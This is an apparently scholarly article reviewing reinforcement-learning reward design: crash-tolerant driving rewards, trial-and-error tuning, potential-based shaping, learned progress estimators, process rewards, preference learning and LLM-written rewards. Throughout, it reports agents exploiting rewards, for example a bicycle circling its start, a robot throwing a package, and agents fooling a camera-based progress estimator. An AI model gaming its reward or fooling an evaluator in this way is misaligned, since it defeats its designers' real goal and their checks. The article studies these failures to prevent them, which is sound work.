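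The other two reward functions ranked the runs correctly but allowed a great deal of risk. One, for crossing junctions with a blocked view, gave −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time ran out and +0.8 for getting across, by the survey's estimates. Compared with waiting, about five successful crossings made up for one crash. The strictest of the nine reward functions scored driving the same as staying parked when the car crashed about once per km, which is 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' crash rate.

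These figures depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, and they were calculated without discounting. One of the seven reward functions that failed was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less. But no reasonable change to the assumptions would close a 2,000-fold gap.

A serious argument for small penalties is that large ones can stop a beginner from learning to drive. A beginner that crashes every 2 km under a penalty of 2,000 loses a net 1,998 points per crash. Staying parked scores better, so it learns to do that and never improves. The survey's solution is to start from a policy that can already drive, or to start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. That seems right, because a worse driver needs a smaller penalty to learn, even though its crashes do the same harm.

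Later papers show similar difficulties. *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds on an earlier reward that subtracts 200 for a crash and adds the car's speed in metres per second at every step. At the target speed of 8 m/s, the reward from 26 steps more than offsets the penalty for a crash. The newer version also subtracts 200 at every step on which a collision is imminent, which makes the reward much stricter.

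*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists about 20 coefficients, including a base penalty of 5 for a collision and 3.5 for unnecessary idling. Whether the agent loses more reward for a crash than for a wait depends on how often the idling penalty applies. Designers have little outside guidance on such numbers. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), existing safety standards for cars don't define safety in a form a reward function could use.

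### The eight checks

Comparing runs and finding indifference points are two of eight checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. A reward function that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for methods, with no argument that they are harmless | Shaping in 13 of 19 |
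| 2. Wrong preference | Two runs that people and the reward rank in opposite order | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above parking |
| 3. Wrong attitude to risk | An indifference point that people would reject | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| 4. Loopholes | A bad habit of the trained agent that earns it extra reward | No disasters, but one car hugged the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something people care about that earns and costs nothing | All 10 examined in detail |
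| 6. Redundant outcomes | The same harm counted twice | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Changes to the reward that serve only to improve training | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | No statement of the reward, discount, ending conditions or time step | 9 of the 10 examined in detail |

To check for a loophole, the designer takes a run that contains the bad habit, edits it on paper as little as possible to remove the habit, and calculates the return for both versions. If the original earns more, the reward function rewards the habit. The small number of glaring loopholes in the survey is weak evidence of good design, because a team working by trial and error would notice a car driving in circles and change the reward before publishing.

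The result for missing outcomes depends on the survey's list of eight: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on the world outside. A shorter list would lead to fewer gaps being found. Redundancy is easier to overlook than a missing outcome. For example, a collision penalty and a charge for repairs both count damage to the car, but only the collision penalty covers injuries, and only the repair charge covers ordinary wear. Removing collision damage from one of them fixes the overlap while keeping the rest.

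The checks apply to any reward function, including one that a language model has written.

### Tuning by trial and error

When a trained agent misbehaves, most designers change the reward and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox et al., 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had refined their latest reward this way. The paper also studied the consequences in a small game called Hungry Thirsty.

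The agent lives on a grid, with food in one corner and water in another. It can move, eat or drink, and its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Eating stops hunger for only one step, so the agent should eat as often as it can. But it can't eat while thirsty, and after each drink it has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. It therefore has to keep walking between food and water. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

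Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of the reward and ranked the versions by the true score. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. One version of the reward scored 232,055 over all of training with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. Each version had only ten runs, so chance must account for some of the disagreement, but the largest differences held up when the researchers repeated those runs many more times.

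Next, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. A graph showed them the true score as the agent trained. Of the 30, 53% submitted rewards that failed to encode the task, because even the best policy for those rewards didn't achieve the best score when food and water were as far apart as possible. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards worked.

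Some participants had also overfitted the reward, tuning it to one learning set-up at the expense of others. Booth and colleagues could test for this in the 22 participants (of 30) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

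"Clearly better" meant beating the final choice by 20,000 points over 5,000 games, which is only four more steps without hunger per game. Doing so with any one of the three algorithms was enough, so the 68% may overstate the problem. The 53% is more worrying because it doesn't depend on how well any agent learned.

The main cause of the failures was a misunderstanding of what reward is for. Most participants (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned rewards in that order, without working out how those rewards would add up over time. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. With these values, an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 at every step without ever eating, even though the values look sensible.

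Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent gets there before becoming thirsty. It earns 2.7 points on the way and about 10 while eating, then loses 9 on the thirsty walk back. The total is about 3.7 points in 28 steps, while standing at the water for the same 28 steps would have earned 8.4.

Checking a reward directly against human judgement may help. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people choosing between rewards for the same game were shown a score for how well each reward agreed with human preferences over runs. Their rate of picking rewards that trained good policies rose by 41%, though only 11 people took part.

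### The best reward for a limited learner

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced Hungry Thirsty to show that a designer can gain by giving the agent a reward that differs from the designer's own measure of success. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 rewards on agents that lived for 75,000 steps, and measured success by the number of steps without hunger. Rewarding the agent only for those steps did very poorly.

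The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. The agent was hungry most of the time, and while hungry it lost an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty, although thirst doesn't count in the designer's measure. The size of this penalty mattered a great deal. Without the penalty, the agent was slow to learn that drinking leads to eating. When rewards made relief from thirst too attractive, the agent drank at the expense of eating.

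In another of their games, food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes, so the agent had already learned to open them when the food arrived.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, states the general problem. The designer has a fixed measure U, which scores a whole history h. The agent G learns from its own reward R in an environment M. The task is to choose the R that gives the highest expected score on the designer's measure:

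R* = the R that maximises E[U(h)], where h is the history that G produces in M when it learns from R

If the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the best candidate is by definition at least as good, although a real search may not find it. Only a limited agent can gain from a different reward, because an agent that could already get the highest possible score from the designer's reward would have nothing left to improve.

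Sorg's example is a world with worms in one corner and fish in another. To the designer, eating a worm is worth 0.04 and eating a fish is worth 1, but catching a fish requires carrying a worm to the fish without eating it on the way. The best reward produced agents that ate worms when they lived up to 25,000 steps, and agents that fished when they lived 26,000 steps or more, because learning to fish took about 12,000 steps and the longer-lived agents had time to benefit. Sorg also tried adding the best constant for each lifespan to the designer's reward, but the separately chosen reward still performed better at every lifespan.

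The best training reward therefore depends on the agent and on how long it has to learn. This dependence leads to what Booth and colleagues call overfitting, where a reward that makes up for one learner's weaknesses may not suit a learner with different weaknesses.

### When trial and error is justified

A designer could not have derived the thirst penalty of 0.04 from theory and had to find it by search. The results of Singh and colleagues are a good reason to search for such values. Trial runs can also show designers what they forgot to specify. In Sorg's example, a car drives on the shoulder of the road because its designer did not rule that out, and the designer discovers the omission by watching it happen.

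*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* accepts trial and error for tuning a separate training aid and for correcting the goal when a run changes the designer's understanding of it. It objects to tuning a single function that both defines success and helps the agent learn, because a change that speeds up learning may also change the goal. Such tuning also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, since the reward suits whichever algorithm the designer used for tuning.

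Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the problem and one to help the algorithm learn. Knox adds that designers should plot the return from each during training. If the return from the second reward rises while the return from the first falls, the second reward is leading the agent away from the goal.

This is good advice, but it relies on measuring the true return in enough different situations. The participants in the study could see the true score and still submitted rewards that failed in the hard layout. They trained each agent with only one placement of food and water, so a good score showed only that the reward worked for that placement.

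### Tests in place of weights

In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (AAAI 2026), Yu, Wu and Ke try to avoid choosing weights altogether. The designer writes pass-fail tests that define success and numerical measures that guide the agent towards it. For a simulated two-legged walker, the tests might require an upright torso, a minimum height and a minimum speed.

The algorithm compares pairs of runs. The run that passes more tests is better. If they pass the same number, the better run is the one that passes the test past runs have failed most often. If they are still tied, the algorithm compares the numerical measures, starting with the one that has improved least. One network learns to give better runs higher scores, and another spreads each score over the steps of the run to produce an ordinary reward.

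On several simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way matched or beat agents trained on carefully handwritten rewards. The handwritten reward for running gave standing height three times the weight of an upright torso, yet the agent trained on it stayed upright and ran too low. The test-driven agent met both requirements and ran at about the same speed, but it learned more slowly at first and moved less steadily. When Yu and colleagues switched to PPO, another common learning algorithm, the test-driven version fell well behind on some tasks.

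They also prove that training moves a policy closer to passing every test, provided that runs closer to passing never score lower than runs further away. Nobody can measure that distance during training, so the algorithm ranks runs with its comparison rules instead. The proof doesn't cover cases where those rules get the order wrong.

Counting tests can also bring back the problem with the parked car. Suppose a car has three tests: no collision, an average speed above 40 km/h and no harsh braking. A parked car fails only the speed test, while a car that drives fast into a wall without braking fails only the collision test. Each passes two tests, so the one that passed the harder test ranks higher. If past runs have seldom averaged above 40 km/h, that is the car that crashed. Adding a fourth test for near misses would reverse the ranking, but this amounts to giving safety more weight.

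## Adding signals of partial progress

Booth and colleagues recommend a second reward to help the algorithm learn. This reward is usually for partial progress. An untrained parcel robot may almost never reach the door, but it will often get a few metres closer. Rewarding those metres separates better runs from worse ones long before the first delivery. Shaping rewards of this kind were common in the published driving papers.

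### Ten steps from the goal

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, ten steps from a goal. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and ends the run. To help, the designer adds 1 point for each step closer and nothing for a step back. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

An agent that walks straight to the goal earns

(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) + 10 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.6 + 9.1 = 18.7

An agent that steps forward and back for ever earns a point on every other step:

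1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

The agent earns much more reward by never reaching the goal. Increasing the reward for reaching the goal does not reliably fix this. An agent next to the goal would enter it only if the goal were worth more than about 49 points, and this threshold rises to about 499 with γ = 0.999.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Circling earned reward because the agent was rewarded for the half of each lap spent riding towards the goal and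 not penalised for the half spent riding away.

### A shaping reward that cancels out

The agent needs to lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the exact form this must take, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then adds this to the task reward:

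F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything in the middle cancels, like the folding sections of a telescope. After N steps, what remains is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't change the potential of the state it starts in. The other term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, and it is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. In both cases, shaping adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so it can't change which policy is best.

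In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so that it is −10 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forward earns 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and stepping back again earns 0.99 × (−10) + 9 = −0.90. Walking to the goal, stepping back and forth forever, and standing still forever (at 0.1 per step) each earn 10 points of discounted shaping reward in total. The totals therefore differ only by the reward for reaching the goal, which gives the agent that walks there 19.1 points, compared with 10 for the other two.

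Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Runs that end need some care. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits that both end the run. One earns 100 points and has a potential of 10. The other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. From a state with zero potential, the first exit is worth 100 + 10γ and the second 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the worthless exit whenever γ is above about 0.1. Grześ's solution is to count the potential as zero in whatever state a run stops, even if only a time limit stopped it. (If the algorithm adds an estimate of later rewards at the time limit, as Knox advises, the run hasn't really ended and the potential can stay.)

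### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem covers which policy is best, but not how soon the agent will find it. If Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the goal and a wall blocks the direct path, shaping will draw the agent into a dead end beside the goal. The agent may then take longer to learn the way around the wall than it would have without shaping.

Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial value estimates include Φ. Φ therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are good, and the learner needs time to correct a bad guess.

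The theorem also doesn't provide a good Φ. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the best return the agent could get from there, because the agent would then only have to look one step ahead. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate instead. On a grid where moves succeeded 80% of the time, they divided the number of squares to the goal by 0.8, and they report that potentials like this can greatly reduce learning time. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most tests of potential-based shaping have used grids and other small systems, while robotics has mostly relied on ordinary shaping. The theorem's guarantee holds for tasks of any size, but there is less evidence that potential-based shaping speeds up learning on large ones.

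If the task reward is wrong, potential-based shaping preserves the mistake. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was supposed to push a package gently to a target. Trained on a reward written by a language model, it threw the package there instead. Adding a potential based on the package's distance from the target would leave throwing as good a strategy under that reward as before, and might help the agent discover it sooner.

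### Estimating a robot's progress from video

In a simulator, one line of code can compute the distance to the goal, but a real robot folding a towel has no such measurement. Researchers therefore train vision-language models to estimate, from a video of the robot and the text instruction, how complete the task is.

The easiest way to label progress for training is by elapsed time. If a successful demonstration lasts 100 frames, frame 30 gets the label 30%. But a network trained on these labels can learn to estimate how long the robot has been moving instead of how much of the task it has completed, because most robot recordings show successes, where time and progress rise together.

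In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure from videos of successes by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. They trained models on 45,000 recordings, each with a score from 1 to 5 for the whole attempt. They also tested 22 models, including leading general-purpose ones, and none did well across all tasks.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. They used clock labels for the successful attempts and also trained the model to pick the better attempt from two videos, which let them use failures that nobody had scored. On successful runs in new scenes, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with elapsed time. A clock would score 1 on this measure, and a version trained on clock labels alone scored 0.93. The full model was better at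 ranking failed, partial and successful attempts, scoring 0.64 against 0.31 for the clock-only version, where 1 is a perfect order.

*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress without relying on elapsed time. Its model receives a few frames from one successful demonstration, each marked with a percentage, and compares the robot's current view with them. If it puts 30% of its weight on the frame marked 25% and 70% on the frame marked 70%, its estimate is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 70 = 56.5%. AI models assigned the training labels using a written marking scheme for each task, so the label stays level when the robot stalls and falls when the robot drops something.

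Liu and colleagues compared several models on 1,101 runs of 90 new tasks. A model judged the outcome correctly if it placed the final state in the correct third of the scale. Robo-Dopamine is an earlier model from 2025. *TOPReward* (2026) puts its training data at more than 3,400 hours. GPT-6-Astra is OpenAI's general-purpose model.

| Model | Robot training data | Outcomes judged correctly | Average error, in percentage points |
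|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | Over 3,400 hours | 50.5% | 24.1 |
| Robometer 4B | About 1,060,000 recordings | 54.6% | 22.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 45,000 recordings | 57.3% | 18.5 |
| GPT-6-Astra | None specific to this task | 80.9% | 12.0 |
| Yuheng 27B | 16,321 recordings | 78.7% | 9.8 |

Half of the runs ended in the lowest third, so a model that always output "failed" would have scored 50%. The first three models scored barely above that, and a preview of Robo-Dopamine's successor reached 73.1%. In one run, the robot lifted a fork and then dropped it outside the box, so its true progress fell from 70% to 0%. Yuheng's estimate fell from 68% to 3%, while Robometer's stood at 71%.

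The comparison favours Yuheng in some ways. Its developers built the test and labelled it by the same method as the training data, although people checked the labels. Most of the rival models can't use reference frames, and GPT-6-Astra, which did receive them, roughly tied with Yuheng. Liu and colleagues provide more convincing evidence by training the same network with clock labels on successful runs only. That version judged 50.6% of outcomes correctly, with an average error of 24.6 points, while the full model judged 78.7% correctly, with an average error of 9.8 points.

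Video played backwards is a common substitute for recordings of real mistakes, and Robometer's training includes it. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out that reversed video can be physically impossible and may look nothing like a real error. For example, reversing a demonstration of placing a cup shows a hand carefully picking it up, not a cup being dropped. They released 3,156 recordings of robots handling parcels and medicine bottles, 263 of which contain real mistakes followed by recovery.

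Their model, REMORA, also keeps a record of earlier frames, because a robot reaching for its second parcel looks much like one reaching for its first. It predicts how likely each level of progress is and picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate. Averaging could mislead, because if 10% and 60% both seem plausible, their average of 35% is wrong either way. On the bottle task, REMORA's method had an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 6.0 when the researchers took the median of the same predictions. These errors are lower than Yuheng's largely because REMORA was tested on the two tasks it was trained on. On parcels, only one of the 196 test runs contained a mistake.

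### From estimate to reward

More accurate estimates seem to produce better robot policies. In simulated tasks, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained on it. Learned progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, but a learned pass-or-fail judgement did clearly worse.

On a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less. Training with RoboReward reached only 55%, because that model often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the run early and reinforced the error. Robometer's developers measured each rate over 20 trials.

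Robometer could succeed on the arm despite its poor score on Yuheng's test because a learning algorithm mainly needs better runs to earn more than worse ones, even if the percentages themselves are off. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also notes that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress faithfully. Conversely, an accurate model may be too slow to consult at every step.

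How the designer uses the estimate also matters. If the estimate is the reward at every step, a robot that hovers at 90% forever earns 0.9 / (1 − 0.99) = 90 points, far more than it could get by finishing. The corridor example had the same problem, and the remedy is the same. Liu and colleagues propose using the estimate as a potential, so that a robot hovering at 90% loses 0.009 points per step, and adding a bonus when the estimate passes a threshold for success.

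The bonus is the weak point because it is part of the task reward, so the theorem does not prevent the robot from earning it with a pose that only looks finished on camera. A separate check of success, such as a sensor in the box, would be safer. The designer should also follow Grześ and set the potential to zero when a run stops. Otherwise, a robot that times out at 60% keeps the credit for that partial progress.

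### Rewarding steps of reasoning

A language model may write a hundred lines of reasoning on a maths problem and receive a single score for the answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a whole solution, from process reward models, which score each step. According to *TDRM* (2025), early studies found that process rewards were better at catching solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps.

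A correct step, such as restating the question, can still be useless. In 2024 Amrith Setlur and colleagues proposed rewarding steps for progress, defined as the change in the chance of eventual success. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) defines that chance as the probability that the model, continuing from the steps so far, will reach a correct answer. To estimate it, a program can have the model finish the problem several times. If 3 of 8 attempts succeed when started before a step and 6 of 8 succeed when started after it, the step earns 6/8 − 3/8 = 0.375. Restating the question earns about zero, and a mistake that lowers the chance of success earns a negative reward.

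These rewards also telescope, so their sum over a solution equals the final chance of success minus the chance at the start. The final chance is 1 or 0 once the answer is known, so the total ranks solutions to a problem exactly as the final mark does. This holds only if the last value comes from checking the answer. If a learned model supplies it, a persuasive wrong answer can score as well as a right one.

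The estimates are noisy and take a lot of compute. When the true chance of success is about a half, eight attempts on each side of a step give a difference with a standard error of 0.25, which would hide most real progress. Reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 200 attempts on each side. If the model never succeeds, every score is zero, as Prakash and Buvanesh found.

Later work mostly still scores steps by the chance of success but looks for better ways to estimate it. *AgentPRM* (2025) studies language models that carry out multi-step tasks. It trains a network to predict the chance of success after each action, so scoring an action doesn't require finishing the task repeatedly. It combines this prediction, called "promise," with a measure of how each step builds on the one before. *TDRM* makes scores smoother by training each step's estimate to agree with the next step's. *Distributional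 Process Reward Models* predicts a range for the chance of success, which a system can use to decide how many attempts to make at a problem.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) rewards each step with the logarithm of 1 − h, where h is the chance that the step goes wrong given that all the earlier steps were right. If three steps have a 10%, 20% and 50% chance of going wrong, the chance that the whole solution is right is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, and the three rewards add up to the logarithm of 0.36. The paper derives this reward from the potential-based form. No reward can be positive, so a model gains nothing by padding its answer with safe steps. However, the formula cannot represent recovery, even though a model that notices and corrects its own mistake has made real progress.

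### Choosing a signal and noticing when it fails

A sparse reward is enough if the untrained agent succeeds now and then. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. On a small grid, agents trained with only the sparse reward succeeded 99.8% of the time, and adding shaping rewards that a language model wrote in one attempt lowered this to 85.3%. On a larger grid, agents succeeded only 2.3% of the time with the sparse reward alone, but 97.6% of the time with shaping rewards that the model had revised after short trial runs.

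| Signal | When to choose it | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward alone | The agent sometimes succeeds from the start | Every run scores the same and success stays at zero |
| Shaping | Something measurable tracks progress | Shaped return rises but success does not |
| Curriculum | Easier versions need the same skill | Success on easy versions, none on the real task |
| Demonstrations | Somebody can already do the task | Good behaviour near the demonstrated path, confusion away from it |
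| Learned estimator | Progress is visible but hard to measure | Estimates stay high when the robot stalls, drops things or does the wrong task |

Wang, Tang and colleagues used two rules to detect problems with shaping rewards. If an agent's average return was above 0.5 but its success rate was below 0.2, they suspected that it was collecting shaping reward without doing the task. If both were below 0.1, the shaping was probably too weak. These thresholds suit their small grids. In tasks such as running, which have no clear moment of success, the first rule raised false alarms.

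A curriculum of easier versions of the task is often worth trying before shaping, because it can leave the reward unchanged and so add no new way to exploit it. Two years after the circling bicycle result, Randløv (2000) changed the physics of the problem instead of the reward, in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*. Only some easier versions help, though, as Prakash and Buvanesh found with their two-branch graphs.

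Demonstrations can also help an agent learn without changing its reward. In the 1990s, Schaal's *Learning From Demonstration* used them to give a learner its starting policy or its first estimates of value, which it could then improve by trial and error. Using demonstrations to define the reward is riskier. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) warns that this biases the reward towards one solution and leaves it undefined in states that the demonstrations don't cover.

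Designers should test a learned progress estimator on examples of failure before using it to train an agent. The estimate should stay level when a robot arm stalls, fall when the arm drops an object, and stay near zero when the arm performs the wrong task well. During training, designers should watch the runs with the highest estimates, because these will include any in which the agent has learned to fool the estimator.

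## Learning or generating the reward instead of writing it

Most passengers can tell a good taxi ride from a bad one, but few could put numbers on the difference, and specialists often get those numbers wrong. Instead of choosing the numbers, a designer can have a program infer the reward from what people do or prefer. If the designer has already written a reward, the agent can treat it as evidence about the true objective. Language models can also write the reward code, which is now common for simulated robots.

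### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the ordinary process of finding a policy for a given reward. It takes a policy, usually in the form of a person's demonstrations, and looks for a reward that would explain it.

The same behaviour can fit several rewards. If a courier always takes the river road instead of the motorway, she may like the view, or she may be avoiding a toll. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every route equally good. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses this ambiguity mathematically. Some of it is harmless. For example, demonstrations can't show whether a reward includes potential-based shaping, but such shaping doesn't change the best policy. The ambiguity about the courier's motive matters more. If the city abolishes the toll,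 a robot that learned to avoid tolls will switch to the motorway, and one that learned to enjoy the view will stay by the river.

The program also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's actions depend on what they want. The simplest is that people always choose the best option. In a less strict model, the probability of choosing a route is proportional to e raised to the power of its return, so a route worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. With either model, if the courier doesn't take the motorway because she has never heard of it, the program will wrongly infer that she prefers other routes.

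Skalse and Abate argue that any simple model of how human preferences relate to behaviour will always be somewhat wrong. They work out how far a demonstrator can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests reducing the error by adding detail to the model by hand or by learning the model from data. Learning it is difficult because the same demonstrations can fit different explanations. Someone who takes a longer route, for example, may like that route or may plan badly.

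### Learning from comparisons

People can often judge how well a task is done even if they can't do it themselves. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of an agent and marked which was better, or that the two were equal or impossible to compare. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the method into four phases: the agent produces runs, a person compares pairs of clips, a network learns a reward from the answers, and the agent trains on that reward. The cycle then repeats with the agent's new behaviour.

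The network learns from the answers through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If G_A and G_B are the total rewards that the network predicts for two clips, then

P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B))

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 raises it to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 4 to 98%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. The totals are usually undiscounted, which amounts to assuming that people don't care when something happens within a clip.

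The training loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the person's choice. If the network predicts a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 when the person picks the higher-scored clip and 2.13 when they pick the other. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss.

The formula depends only on the difference between the clips' total rewards, so comparing clips of equal length can't show whether every step should earn an extra constant reward. That constant matters when the agent can end a run early, as with the car that gained by crashing in the first minute.

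The formula also makes the questionable assumption that people become more certain of their choice as the gap in value grows. For example, if two deliveries are identical except that one arrives ten seconds sooner, almost everyone will choose the faster one, although the difference hardly matters. To predict this, the network has to exaggerate the value of ten seconds.

People may also judge a clip by where it is heading rather than by the total reward earned in it. Suppose one clip shows the parcel robot rolling towards the door and another shows it rolling away. If only arrival earns reward, both totals are zero and the formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either clip, but most people would choose the first. The network then learns to reward movement towards the door, so the learned reward mixes the goal with a hint about how to reach it.

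Biases that people share don't average out over many comparisons the way random mistakes tend to. *B-Pref* (2021) warns that ignoring how people are irrational or biased can lead to poor inference. But most methods still follow the 2017 approach closely, according to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026).

### Treating a written reward as evidence

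Singh and colleagues studied how a designer's reward can make up for the agent's limits. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) deals instead with the limits of the designer. In its example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The reward works when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava, which the reward doesn't cover, and drives through it.

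Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants. Its central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. The robot therefore considers many possible true rewards, each with its own weights w on the types of terrain, and updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(w given the written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

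P(w) is the belief before seeing Alice's reward. φ is the average number of squares of each terrain that the robot crosses on the training map when it follows her reward, so w·φ is the value of that behaviour if w is what she really wants. β is higher for a more competent designer. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written, so a w is not favoured just because it makes every reward look good.

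On a training map without lava, the lava count is zero whatever reward Alice writes, so the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). The robot learns from her reward that she prefers dirt to grass, but its belief about lava does not change.

The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose it assigns equal probability to rewards of −10, 0 and +10 for crossing a lava square. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take a short cut across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample several sets of reward weights from its beliefs and choose the path whose lowest reward across those sets is highest. Each lava square then counts as −10, so the robot goes round the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes variants that take the worst case for each state or for the whole run, or that compare each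 state with a baseline.

In simulated maps, this robot avoided lava far more often than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robot had a harder inference to make, because the behaviour it reasoned from was planned using the classifier's labels and no longer had a simple relation to the raw readings.

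A cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even something valuable like a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will be important. The method's candidate rewards must also include one close to the true reward. Each inference requires solving a planning problem, which is slow in complex environments.

Inverse reward design has a more basic limit because it assumes that the designer's reward worked as intended when she tested it. It helps with situations that Alice never considered, but if her reward already causes crashes on the training map, the robot will treat those crashes as evidence of what she wants. It therefore wouldn't fix most of the published driving rewards, which scored ordinary crashes wrongly.

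### Language models that write reward code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the trial and error that most designers do by hand. The system gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code without its reward function. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and the system trained an agent on each and scored the agents with a fixed performance metric. GPT-4 then received the best function, with a report on how each of its components had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search ran for five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 reward functions per task.

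Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by specialists on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. When GPT-4 received only the metric, without the component reports, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. Eureka also improved on human rewards when it started from them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which variables matter but are worse at combining them, which fits the mistakes Booth and colleagues observed in Hungry Thirsty.

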